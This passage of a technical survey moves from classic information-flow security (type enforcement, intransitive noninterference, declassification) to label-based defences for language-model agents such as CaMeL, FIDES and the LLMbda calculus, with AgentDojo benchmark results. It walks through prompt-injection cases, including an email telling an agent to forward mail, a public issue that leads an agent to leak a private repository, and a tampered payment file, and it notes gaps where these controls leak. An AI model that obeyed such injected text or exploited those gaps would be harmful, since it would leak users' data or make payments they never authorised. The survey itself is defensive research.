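2. No program can remove or change the labels between labelling and printing.
3. The labeller prints the correct labels.

Boebert and Kain first tried integrity levels like Biba's, but no assignment of levels worked. If labelled and unlabelled data have the same level, the rules do not distinguish them, so a hostile program can strip the labels off. Giving labelled data a lower level has the same shortcomings. Giving them a higher level seems more natural, but information then has to flow upward in integrity, so every module in the pipeline needs an exemption from the rules.

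They replaced the levels with type enforcement. Every object has a type, and a table lists what each module may do with each type:

| Module | Unlabelled data | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| User's programs | Read and write | No access |
| Labeller | Read | Read and write |
| Output driver | No access | Read |

A second table controls which module may start which. A user's program can start the labeller but not the output driver.

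The first table shows that only the labeller writes labelled data and that the output driver reads only labelled data. Boebert and Kain therefore needed a formal proof only for the labeller's code, to show that it looks up the right label and finds the top and bottom of the page. They relied on inspection and testing to show that the output driver does not change the labels. Previous efforts had mostly proved that a labeller works correctly when it runs, but not that it must run.

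The firm can copy the table by making draft plans one type and approved plans another. The planner reads and writes drafts, the evaluator reads drafts and writes approved plans, and the executor reads only approved plans. The table prevents the planner from bypassing the evaluator or altering a plan after approval. But proving that the evaluator reviews plans correctly would require an exact specification of a good review, which the firm does not have.

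Type enforcement remained in use after the Secure Ada Target. *Using Type Enforcement to Assure a Configurable Pipeline*, by Hoffman, Greve and Smith, applies it to an email guard in which an administrator chooses the filters and their order, and the system makes every message pass through them in that order. The US National Security Agency later included type enforcement in a Linux release. In Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release*, one of the inventors of assured pipelines recommended it for building hardened web and mail servers.

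### Why ordinary noninterference rejects the pipeline

Boebert and Kain described a mechanism. The firm might try stating the requirement independently of any mechanism by using noninterference, which compares a full run with one from which the forbidden actions have been removed.

In a run with three actions, the planner writes a plan, the evaluator approves it, and the executor carries it out and reports what it did. Since the planner may not interfere with the executor, the ordinary purge deletes the planner's action. In the purged run, the evaluator has no plan to approve and the executor reports that it had nothing to do. The reports differ, so the definition classifies the pipeline as insecure, although every step followed the intended route. Any pipeline in which the executor's behaviour depends on an approved plan fails in the same way.

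Adding planner ⇝ executor to the policy would make the pipeline comply, but would also let the planner send unreviewed plans to the executor. Rushby found only one way for a system to satisfy the original policy under the ordinary definition. The evaluator would need two isolated halves, one that receives plans and one that instructs the executor, which would make it useless because its instructions could not depend on the plans.

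### Haigh and Young's revised purge

Goguen and Meseguer suggested a way to handle such policies in their first paper on noninterference, but the method was incorrect. Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment. They saw that whether an action may affect an observer depends on what happens afterwards. So the planner's action should stay in the run if the evaluator acts later and could have passed on that action's effects.

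Rushby made their definition precise with a function called *ipurge*, for "intransitive purge". It works backward from the end of a run and keeps a set of parties through which information can still reach the observer. At the start, this set contains only the observer. For each action, there are two possibilities:

- If the party that performed the action may interfere with any member of the set, *ipurge* keeps the action and adds that party to the set.
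- Otherwise, *ipurge* deletes the action and leaves the set unchanged.

A system is secure if each party's outputs are the same after the full run as after the run that *ipurge* leaves. With the executor as observer, the order of the actions makes a difference:

| Position | Plan, review, execute | Review, plan, execute |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Keeps "execute" | Keeps "execute" |
| Middle | Keeps "review", because evaluator ⇝ executor | Deletes "plan", because only the executor is in the set |
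| First | Keeps "plan", because the evaluator is now in the set | Keeps "review", because evaluator ⇝ executor |
| Result | Plan, review, execute | Review, execute |

In the run that begins with the plan, *ipurge* deletes nothing, so the executor may act on the plan. In the other run, the evaluator acts before the plan exists and cannot pass it on, so the executor must behave as if there were no plan.

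This definition also catches a planner that swaps its plan after approval. In the run "plan, review, new plan, execute", *ipurge* keeps the original plan and deletes the new one. If the executor opens the planner's latest file, it will act on the new plan, so the system fails the test.

For transitive policies, *ipurge* deletes exactly the same actions as the ordinary purge. Rushby therefore argued that the intransitive definition should be the general one and that researchers had developed the special case first by historical accident.

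### Proving that a system keeps to the route

Rushby also adapted the unwinding theorem, keeping two of its three conditions. The third, step consistency, requires that if an observer cannot tell two states apart, it still cannot after the same action is taken in both. This is too strict when an intermediary is allowed to pass on information that the observer could not see before.

Rushby gives an example with four parties, U, V, W and X, where U and V may influence X only through W. U sets register *u* to 1, V sets register *v* to 2, and W stores the sum of *u* and *v* in register *x*, which X can read. The system follows the policy, but two states that differ only in *u* look the same to X until W acts, and then look different.

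He therefore required only weak step consistency:

If *s* ~*u* *t* and *s* ~*dom*(*a*) *t*, then *step*(*s*, *a*) ~*u* *step*(*t*, *a*).

The two states must now look the same to the observer, *u*, and to the party that performs the action, *dom*(*a*). In the example, W can see registers *u* and *v*, so the condition no longer applies to pairs of states that differ in those registers. Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem kept the stricter condition, and Rushby thought the theorem was probably either false or applicable to very few systems.

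The change also removes one of Rushby's two conditions on access rights, the one that would have given the executor access to everything the planner can read. The remaining condition limits who may write what others can read. If the reference monitor assumptions hold, the firm therefore only has to look for forbidden pairs of writers and readers, such as when the planner can write a file that the executor can read.

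### Van der Meyden's objection

The revised purge still accepts some systems that leak. Eggert and colleagues describe an example by Ron van der Meyden with two high-level users, H1 and H2. H1 may pass information to a low-level user, L, through a downgrader, D1, and H2 may do so through another downgrader, D2. Neither high-level user may interfere with the other's downgrader.

Suppose H1 acts, then H2, then D1, then D2, and the system shows L the number 1. If H2 acts before H1 and the rest of the run stays the same, the system shows L the number 2, so L learns which high-level user acted first. The revised purge allows this because a downgrader acts after each high-level user, so *ipurge* keeps all four actions in their original order.

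But neither downgrader could have told L the order in which H1 and H2 acted. D1 may know only about H1's action and its own, and D2 only about H2's action and its own. Even if they pooled what they know, they could not tell whether H1 or H2 acted first, because they have no common clock. In the firm, H1 and H2 could be the planners for clients A and B, D1 and D2 their evaluators, and L a public notice board. If both clients want to buy the same company, the board could reveal which client moved first, although neither evaluator released that fact.

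*On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) states the principle behind the objection: anything a party knows about others should follow from the combined knowledge of the parties that can affect it.

His alternative, TA-security, defines the most that each party may know after a run. For a party *u*, a run α and a further action *a*:

- *ta*ᵤ of the empty run is empty.
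- If *dom*(*a*) may not interfere with *u*, then *ta*ᵤ(α*a*) = *ta*ᵤ(α).
- Otherwise, *ta*ᵤ(α*a*) = (*ta*ᵤ(α), *ta*₍dom(a)₎(α), *a*).

The last line means that *u* keeps what it was already allowed to know and adds the action and everything its performer was allowed to know at that moment. A system is TA-secure if any two runs that give *u* the same permitted knowledge look the same to *u*.

In the example, D1 passes on only that H1 acted, and D2 only that H2 acted. L is therefore permitted to know the same things whichever high-level user went first. The system fails TA-security because it shows L a different number in each case.

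Van der Meyden (2015) proved that Rushby's unwinding conditions are sound and complete for TA-security, meaning that any system that meets them is TA-secure and that the method can succeed for every TA-secure system. Rushby's proof method was therefore stricter than the definition he paired it with, and would have rejected the leaking example. Van der Meyden also showed that a system is TA-secure if its access rules fit the policy, so the firm's check of writers and readers remains useful.

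### What TA-security still permits

TA-security limits what an intermediary may know, but it does not require the intermediary to look at what it passes on. *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2012) gives the example of a downgrader that forwards an email attachment without opening it. The firm's evaluator could similarly approve a plan without opening the attached spreadsheet.

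Van der Meyden's stricter definition, TO-security, lets a party pass on only what it has observed. Eggert and colleagues showed that a program can check a finite system for TA-security in polynomial time, but that no program can decide TO-security for every finite system. The firm could avoid this problem by having the monitor build each approved plan only from text that it has put in the evaluator's context.

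The firm may later want to split its evaluator into a fact-checker and a confidentiality reviewer. Van der Meyden proved that a system that satisfies the new policy also satisfies the original, provided the new policy lets part of one role interfere with part of another only where the original let the first role interfere with the second. This holds for TA-security, TO-security and both purge definitions.

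These definitions assume a deterministic system with a fixed policy. In *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang considered several ways to extend TA-security to systems whose outputs can vary for the same input, as a language model's can. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) likewise identifies several candidate definitions for policies that change over time. The firm would have to choose among them if its policy changed whenever a role opened a client's files.

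### Nontransitive policies for separate modules

Some policies forbid information from reaching a destination even through an intermediary. Lu and Zhang called these policies nontransitive. In their example, Alice trusts Bob with her information, and Bob trusts Charlie with his, but Alice does not want her information to reach Charlie. Bob may send Charlie his own data, but nothing that depends on Alice's.

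In 2021, Ahmadpanah, Askarov and Sabelfeld, in *Nontransitive Policies Transpiled*, showed how to reduce these policies to ordinary noninterference. They gave each module one label for the data it starts with and another for the data it may hold at the end. Each label is a set of possible sources:

| Module | Label of starting data | Label of final data |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | {A} | {A} |
| Bob | {B} | {A, B} |
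| Charlie | {C} | {B, C} |

Data may flow from one label to another if the first set is a subset of the second. Alice's data can flow to Bob, because {A} is a subset of {A, B}, but not to Charlie, because {A} is not a subset of {B, C}. This relation is transitive, as Denning required. Bob cannot relay Alice's data to Charlie, because the label on the data records where they came from, not where they are now.

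To apply the labels, Ahmadpanah and colleagues rewrite the program so that it copies all its starting data into temporary variables, does its work there, and copies the results into separate final variables. They proved that the original program satisfies the nontransitive policy exactly when the rewritten one satisfies ordinary noninterference. Developers can therefore use existing tools. Ahmadpanah and colleagues tested the method on Java programs with the analyser JOANA.

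The firm might want such a policy for its scoring criteria, which the evaluator needs but the executor should never learn. Taken strictly, however, the policy would prevent the evaluator from approving any plan, because approval depends on the criteria. An intransitive policy, by contrast, would let the evaluator send the executor all the criteria, so the firm needs to limit how much the evaluator releases.

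### What the intermediary may release

An intransitive policy specifies the route information must take, but not what the intermediary lets through. Rushby noted that deciding what Crypto and Bypass must do is "a separate problem". An evaluator that approves every plan without reading it would still satisfy the firm's policy.

The deliberate release of secret information is called declassification, because it lowers the information's confidentiality label. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, sorted rules for it by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when it may happen. They placed intransitive noninterference under "where". For the trusted program that tells the planner whether its plan has passed, the firm could set these rules:

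| Dimension | Rule for the evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|
| What | Only "pass" or "fail" |
| Who | The firm, not the planner, decides how many plans receive a verdict |
| Where | Only the trusted program sends verdicts |
| When | Only after the evaluator has finished its review |

Sabelfeld and Sands express "what" by stating which secrets must remain indistinguishable. If a program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, it must produce the same public output for any two odd numbers and for any two even ones. In the firm, if two sets of criteria give a plan the same verdict, the planner must receive the same message under both. A program that also sent the evaluator's reasons could break this rule, because the reasons might differ even when the verdict is the same.

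Limiting the content of each release is not enough. Sabelfeld and Sands imagine a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, he can collect the whole number over several purchases. A planner that submits many plans could similarly work out the scoring criteria from the verdicts, so the firm needs a rule about who controls the number of verdicts.

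A stronger rule about "who", called robust declassification, requires that an attacker who can manipulate the system learn no more than one who only watches it. Suppose an attacker puts text on a web page that leads the planner to include client A's merger plans in a draft, and the evaluator approves the draft for release. The attacker learns something he could not have learned by watching, so the release is not robust.

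Rules about "what" can also permit more than their author intended. Under the definition called delimited release, a programmer lists the expressions whose values a program may reveal, and the definition compares only runs in which those values are equal. If the list contains an encrypted secret, and each secret has a different encrypted form, equal encrypted values mean equal secrets. A program could therefore publish the secret itself and still satisfy the definition. Listing a summary of A's merger plans would cause the same problem if the summary were detailed enough to determine their full text.

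Delimited release does not control the route information takes either. Sabelfeld and Sands give a program that reveals a permitted value through an ordinary assignment and never runs the statement meant to release it. Similarly, a planner could bypass the evaluator and send a permitted fact directly to the executor without breaking a rule that restricts only what may be released.

The "when" dimension covers conditions such as payment. A system that sells information may release it only after the buyer has paid, and the firm could make its executor wait for client A's payment before sending the final report.

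Sabelfeld and Sands also proposed principles for testing definitions of declassification. One, non-occlusion, requires that a permitted release not hide another leak. The firm's permission to send a verdict should not excuse a program whose response time also reveals the criteria.

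## The case for labels enforced around a language model

Bell and LaPadula designed their rules to confine untrusted programs. Since 2023, several groups have applied the same idea to language models. They treat the model as untrusted, label everything that enters its context, and use ordinary code to determine which actions the resulting label permits.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (June 2026) describes an approach that gives every piece of data an integrity label and a confidentiality label. Data derived from several sources gets the join of their labels. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. *SPA* (2026) traces the confidentiality label to Bell and LaPadula and the integrity label to Biba.

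Developers can filter what a model reads or train it to ignore hostile instructions, but these defences work only some of the time, and an attacker can keep trying. A user who must approve every action soon stops reading the requests. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a mistake or an attack. The dependable safeguard is therefore to limit what the agent can do once it has read certain data. Code can enforce this limit by comparing labels, without interpreting any text. If the labels are correct, a weaker model may complete fewer tasks, but it still cannot take a forbidden action.

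### Prompt injection as an integrity problem

A prompt injection is text that enters a model's context as data but changes what the model does, as an instruction would. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent has permission to read and send mail, so an access matrix would not stop it from obeying.

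These attacks became known in late 2022. They work because a model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, a single sequence of text that contains both the user's request and the attacker's email. In Biba's terms, low-integrity information has modified the agent's high-integrity plan, and the loss of confidential mail is a consequence. Costa and colleagues point out that a confidentiality rule alone does not prevent the injection, although it limits where the hijacked agent can send data.

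The simplest defence is to apply Biba's low-water mark policy to the context. An agent that reads one untrusted email can then no longer take actions that require a trusted context, so it soon loses access to the tools it needs. The designs below try to let an agent use untrusted data without putting that data in the context where it makes decisions.

### One model plans and another reads

Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarizes an email, ordinary code stores the summary and gives the privileged model only a name for it. The privileged model can then call a tool to send the summary without seeing its text.

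An instruction hidden in the email can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot reach the model that chooses the next action. Both models can have the same weights because the pattern separates their conversations.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) develops the pattern further. Its planner writes a program from the user's request before any untrusted data is read. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy when the program calls a tool. *PACE* (2026) describes CaMeL as putting this layer around a model that remains susceptible to attack.

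Suppose the firm's user asks for client A's report to go to the address on A's website. The planner could write this program:

```
page := read A's website
address := ask the quarantined model for the address in page
send the report to address
```

Text on the website cannot add a fourth line, but it can make the quarantined model return a false address. The interpreter therefore also records that *address* depends on the page. If the policy for sending requires a trusted address, the interpreter blocks the last step.

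According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL's designers stated a correctness property but did not prove it, and they called formalization a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking sometimes misses the influence of untrusted data.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents and proves that the extended version has control-flow integrity and is secure relative to a stated policy. Neither property amounts to noninterference, because untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs and so change what an outsider sees. For example, if the firm's program forwards complaints to a manager and files ordinary letters, whoever writes a letter can choose which happens to it.

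### How FIDES hides data from the planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and can also record who may read it. The join of two sets of readers is their intersection, so if Ann and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carl may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both.

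When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. If a field would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can use that name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES substitutes the contents just before the call runs.

A tool call therefore has one label for the context in which the planner chose it and one for each argument. This allows finer policies, such as one for sending messages that requires a trusted choice of tool and a trusted recipient but permits text from a web search in the body.

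Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows information to go to a channel only if everyone who reads the channel is permitted to read that information. The first policy alone is a form of robust declassification, because confidential data can leave only when a trusted context led to the decision to send them.

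Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden data. FIDES lets the planner ask a quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to true or false. The answer's label records its form and source. Costa and colleagues rank the forms by how much information they can carry, with true-or-false answers lowest, then choices from a list, then free text.

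One of their tasks asks an agent to read the top three emails, check whether any of them requests a meeting, and if so create a calendar event. FIDES can carry it out like this:

| Planner's call | What the planner sees | Integrity of the planner's context |
|---|---|---|
| Read three emails | Names of variables that hold the text | Trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, true or false | Name of the variable that holds the answer | Trusted |
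| Inspect the answer | "True" | Untrusted, but only one bit |
| Ask the quarantined model for the event's details | Name of the variable that holds the details | Untrusted, but only one bit |
| Create an event from the details | The call goes to the policy check | Untrusted, but only one bit |

A strict policy would block the last call because it depends partly on an untrusted answer. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that permits the call because a single true-or-false value is unlikely to carry an injection.

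Under the looser policy, an attacker who writes one of the emails can still make the event appear and choose its date and guests, since those details come from the emails. The attacker cannot tell the planner to forward the mailbox, because the attacker's text never reaches the planner. The firm could require these details to be trusted too, but then the agent could no longer do the task.

### Explicit secrecy

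FIDES has different guarantees for integrity and confidentiality. According to Garby and colleagues, its integrity guarantee is noninterference. If the planner's context has a trusted label, no untrusted data have entered it, so different untrusted data would not have changed the planner's choice. This guarantee holds only partly if a policy accepts a one-bit answer from an untrusted source.

The only confidentiality guarantee FIDES provides is explicit secrecy, which forbids copying secret data to public places but does not limit what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of steps. Let *g* be the combined effect on stored data of the steps taken in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that if two sets of stored data *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public part, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) have the same public part as each other.

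The definition of explicit secrecy compares the effects of the same steps on different secrets, but does not cover whether a different secret would have led to different steps. Suppose a planner reads client A's merger plans, then opens one public web page if the takeover is hostile and another if it is friendly. Neither request contains anything from the plans, so explicit secrecy permits both. But anyone who sees which page the planner opened learns whether the takeover is hostile. The definition also leaves out timing and the length of network messages.

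Costa and colleagues deliberately chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property, because they thought noninterference would in effect forbid any tool that might write public data after any tool that might have read secret data. They note that Android monitoring software and web browsers already use explicit secrecy to stop data theft. Garby and colleagues reply that the property is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, and a language model is a clear case because any text it reads may steer what it does next. They are right that the guarantee is weak here, but they do not show that a useful agent could satisfy noninterference.

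### Labelled conversations in the LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved noninterference for every program written in it. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations for conversing with a model.

In this language, the conversation has a label. Sending a message raises that label to its join with the message's label. The model's reply gets the conversation's label, and so does anything that code in the reply computes. The proofs therefore hold whatever a hostile reply contains.

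Two operations control what a conversation contains. *Fork* runs part of a program in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discards the copy. *Clear* empties the conversation. An agent can fork, clear the copy, and show the model an untrusted email there. It then gets back an answer and continues the original conversation without the email in it. The answer is still labelled untrusted. Together, the two operations provide the quarantined half of the dual-LLM pattern.

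A conversation's label can rise during a run, so the calculus also has to prevent the implicit flows that Fenton found in systems with changing labels. The LLMbda interpreter therefore stops any program that tries to send to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret.

### A probabilistic theorem checked in Lean

The main theorem allows for a model that samples its replies at random. Two inputs that look the same to an observer must lead to compatible distributions of what the observer sees. Two distributions are compatible if some distribution totalling at most 100 per cent gives every outcome at least as much probability as each of them does.

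Suppose a role answers a public question after reading one of two versions of client A's file, and sometimes fails to finish:

| Client A's file | "Yes" | "No" | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a merger | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Does not describe one | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The larger figure for "yes" is 60 per cent and the larger figure for "no" is 40 per cent. They add up to 100, so the distributions are compatible, and the unfinished runs could account for the whole difference between the two rows. A role that always finishes might instead say "yes" 70 per cent of the time in one case and 60 per cent in the other. Its larger figures would be 70 per cent for "yes" and 40 per cent for "no", which add up to 110, so the theorem rules out such a role.

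For programs that always finish, compatible distributions must be identical. For other programs, Garby and colleagues proved that the leak, measured as the statistical distance between the two distributions, cannot exceed the average probability of not finishing. In the table, both figures are 10 per cent. Statistical distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions' probabilities. A run stopped by a policy violation also counts as not finishing, so an agent that often violates its policy may leak more.

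To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues defined a second way of running the same program, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes too high for the observer and substitutes a dummy value. This version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same distribution for both inputs. For every result the observer can see, it is also at least as likely as the real program to finish with that result, so its distribution is the one that compatibility requires.

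Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step. They also proved that their interpreter follows the language's rules, assuming the model's replies are independent draws from a fixed distribution for each conversation. The proof is therefore more closely tied to the running code than for CaMeL, whose rules are defined only by its Python implementation. The theorem covers data sources inside the program, but they have not yet extended it to general exchanges with outside tools.

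### Endorsement in one dimension

An agent that may never act on untrusted data cannot do much office work. Endorsement allows exceptions by deliberately raising the integrity of data. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent has a quarantined model sort an incoming email into one of a few categories, then uses the category as the subject line of its reply. The policy for sending mail requires a trusted subject line, so the agent converts the model's answer into one of the permitted categories and endorses it.

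The attacker can choose among the categories but cannot write his own subject. With *n* categories, he controls at most log₂ *n* bits, or 3 bits for eight categories.

A careless endorsement rule might leak secrets along with the newly trusted data. In the LLMbda calculus, each label is a pair of integrity and confidentiality, and endorsement replaces only the integrity part. Under a second theorem, which Garby and colleagues call insulated noninterference, secrets remain protected whatever untrusted data the attacker chooses and however the program endorses it. This protection has the same exception for runs that do not finish. Swapping the two parts of the label gives a matching theorem that declassification cannot raise the integrity of any data.

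The theorem does not establish whether an endorsement is wise. A planner could endorse a whole web page, and the page's author would then have as much authority as the user. Garby and colleagues reduce this risk by having the planner write its endorsements before the agent reads any untrusted data.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a collection of simulated office tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. The version Costa and colleagues used had 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across a workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting and averaged the results over five runs. Their main model was GPT-4o.

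They compared FIDES with a basic planner that reads every tool result directly. The attack counts below leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. The other columns show the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacks:

| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
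| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows that the low-water mark policy made the basic planner safe but cut its completion rate on Slack tasks from 93.3 to 20 per cent. FIDES recovered part of the loss. With policy checks on, its completion rate was on average about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead grew to 16 points, largely because o1 handled variables better. A defence without labels, which asked the model to discard unneeded tools at the start, still allowed 20 attacks.

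In this experiment, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels therefore relied on advance knowledge of every place where an attack could appear, which a firm labelling its own data will not have. The experiment also left out restricted answers of the kind used in the calendar example, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them. The results therefore support hiding data in variables more than they support releasing it one bit at a time.

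### CaMeL and LLMbda on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in their language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking suite. Randori first tries its plan on invented data, where errors cannot reveal or damage anything real, and then runs the finished plan once on the actual accounts. The suite's 16 user tasks and nine attacks make 144 pairs. They ran each pair three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs under attack.

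They also ran CaMeL with two of the models, with and without its policy checks:

| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, no policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
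| CaMeL, with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the third model, Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks and resisted every attack. Across 1,296 runs, only two attacks succeeded against Randori, both with other models.

Policy checks stopped CaMeL from completing nearly half of the tasks it had completed without them, 14 of 32 with one model and 16 of 34 with the other. They also blocked the few attacks that had still succeeded. CaMeL's architecture alone had stopped almost all the attacks, because a planner that writes its program before reading untrusted data will not include a payment in a task that only asks for a summary. Garby and colleagues classed 97 of the 144 pairs as attacks of this easier kind, so only the other 47 really test the labels.

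Randori's advantage over CaMeL is less certain than it appears from the table. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, not all of the CaMeL runs finished, and the margins of error on completed tasks are around 20 percentage points. Even a perfect score on the 47 harder pairs is compatible with a true resistance rate of about 92 per cent.

Strict policies also reduce task completion in systems other than CaMeL. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, a system written in Haskell, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

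### When the user asks the agent to obey a document

Both of Randori's failures came from the same pair of user task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The planner endorses the file because the task requires it. Without endorsement, both the attack and the task fail, and Randori completes 30 tasks instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5.

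CaMeL's designers knew of the same case and excluded it from their threat model. Garby and colleagues see it as a limit of the whole approach, since the attacker's request differs from an honest one only in its meaning. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) argues more generally that CaMeL and FIDES check where a value came from, not whether it is correct, so they must refuse a true value if its only source is untrusted. It proposes accepting a value when enough independently controlled sources confirm it. That might work for a published share price, but the firm has no other source to confirm an instruction in a client's letter.

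Finer checks can reduce refusals. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that checks separately who has the authority to fill each field of an action. For example, an error log may supply the name of the file that failed but cannot set the field that records a manager's approval. The system separately checks whether the action should happen at all. In tests that included 720 AgentDojo episodes and 400 coding tasks, no unauthorized action got through, although the agent safely completed only 231 of the coding tasks. Santos-Grueiro claims only that the system checks each action before it runs, not that the model itself satisfies noninterference.

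All of these designs also depend on knowing which inputs to distrust. FIDES treats its tool descriptions as trusted, but *PACE* considers systems in which attackers can write some of the descriptions the planner reads. An injection there would enter the context under a trusted label.

### Microsoft's prototypes in June 2026

By June 2026, Microsoft had moved the idea from a research planner into product prototypes, and still called it a "promising path". One prototype adds a context label to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The feature is experimental and off by default, and it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

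The prototype targets an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. A stranger opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent that works for someone with access to both then posts the private information as a public comment. The prototype labels the issue public and untrusted, and the private repository's files private and trusted. Once an agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post in public. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can finish without interruption.

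These default labels are coarse. If a colleague copied text from an outside website into a private repository, that text would be labeled trusted.

The same check also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has asked about sales. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. A reply based on both emails may go only to Alex, the one person allowed to read both, so the agent cannot send it to Marco on its own.

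A second prototype, in Microsoft's Agent Framework for Python, supports the dual-LLM pattern. It places untrusted results in variables and gives the agent a quarantined model to query them. If a call violates a policy, the framework blocks it or asks the user, depending on how the developer configured it.

Most existing tools do not supply labels, so Microsoft released a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and adds them. For each new tool, a developer must specify the structure of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and choose or write a policy. The firm would have to do this for every tool its executor uses, from web search to outgoing mail.

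## Writing a read policy for a planner, an evaluator and an executor

FIDES, CaMeL and Microsoft's gateway all enforce whatever policy a developer gives them. To use such a system, the advisory firm has to decide what each of its three roles may read. The policy below is an illustration for an invented firm, and nobody has tested it:

| Data | Planner | Evaluator | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
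| Client A's files | Yes, unless B's files are on the record | Yes, unless B's files are on the record | Only files that an approved plan names, unless B's files are on the record |
| Client B's files | Yes, unless A's files are on the record | Yes, unless A's files are on the record | Only files that an approved plan names, unless A's files are on the record |
| Web pages of unknown origin | Only through a quarantined model | Only through a quarantined model | Only through a quarantined model |
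| Scoring criteria | No | Yes | No |

The roles also read one another's output. The evaluator reads the planner's drafts, the executor reads only approved plans, and the planner receives a verdict of "pass" or "fail".

### A model for each rule

Bell and LaPadula's labels are enough to control who can read the scoring criteria. The planner's and executor's labels lack the category *criteria*, and nothing either role does during a job should change this.

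The policy needs Biba's integrity ordering to handle web pages. The rule in the table is strict integrity, except that a role may see a quarantined model's short answer in a fixed format once ordinary code has endorsed it.

The rule for clients A and B is a Chinese Wall, so it needs a record of past access. *ClawLess* (2026) explains that without such a record, a fixed policy for an untrusted agent must either keep it away from every sensitive file or cut off its outgoing connections, even if the agent never opens a sensitive file.

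Existing policy languages can express the wall. *A decidable policy language for history-based transaction monitoring* (2009) writes it as a condition on a log of events, each of which names an object's dataset and conflict class. *LEANGUARD* (2026) offers agent developers three operators for conditions on the past. *Previous* refers to the last relevant event, *once* to anything that happened earlier, and *since* to a condition that has held from some earlier event onward. With these operators, the firm's rule for client A is

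allow *read*(A) only if not *once*(*read*(B)),

and the rule for client B is the same with the letters exchanged. *LEANGUARD* includes a proof in Lean that the checker returns "true" exactly when the recorded history satisfies the formula. The proof doesn't help if a read is missing from the record.

*Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (2010) states a similar but harsher rule in terms of influence. A consultant who contacts one company may no longer contact its competitor, and one who tries to contact both loses access to both. Under Brewer and Nash's rules, a refused request carries no penalty. The harsher rule would be a poor choice for the firm, because an attacker could end a job just by getting the planner to ask for the other client's files.

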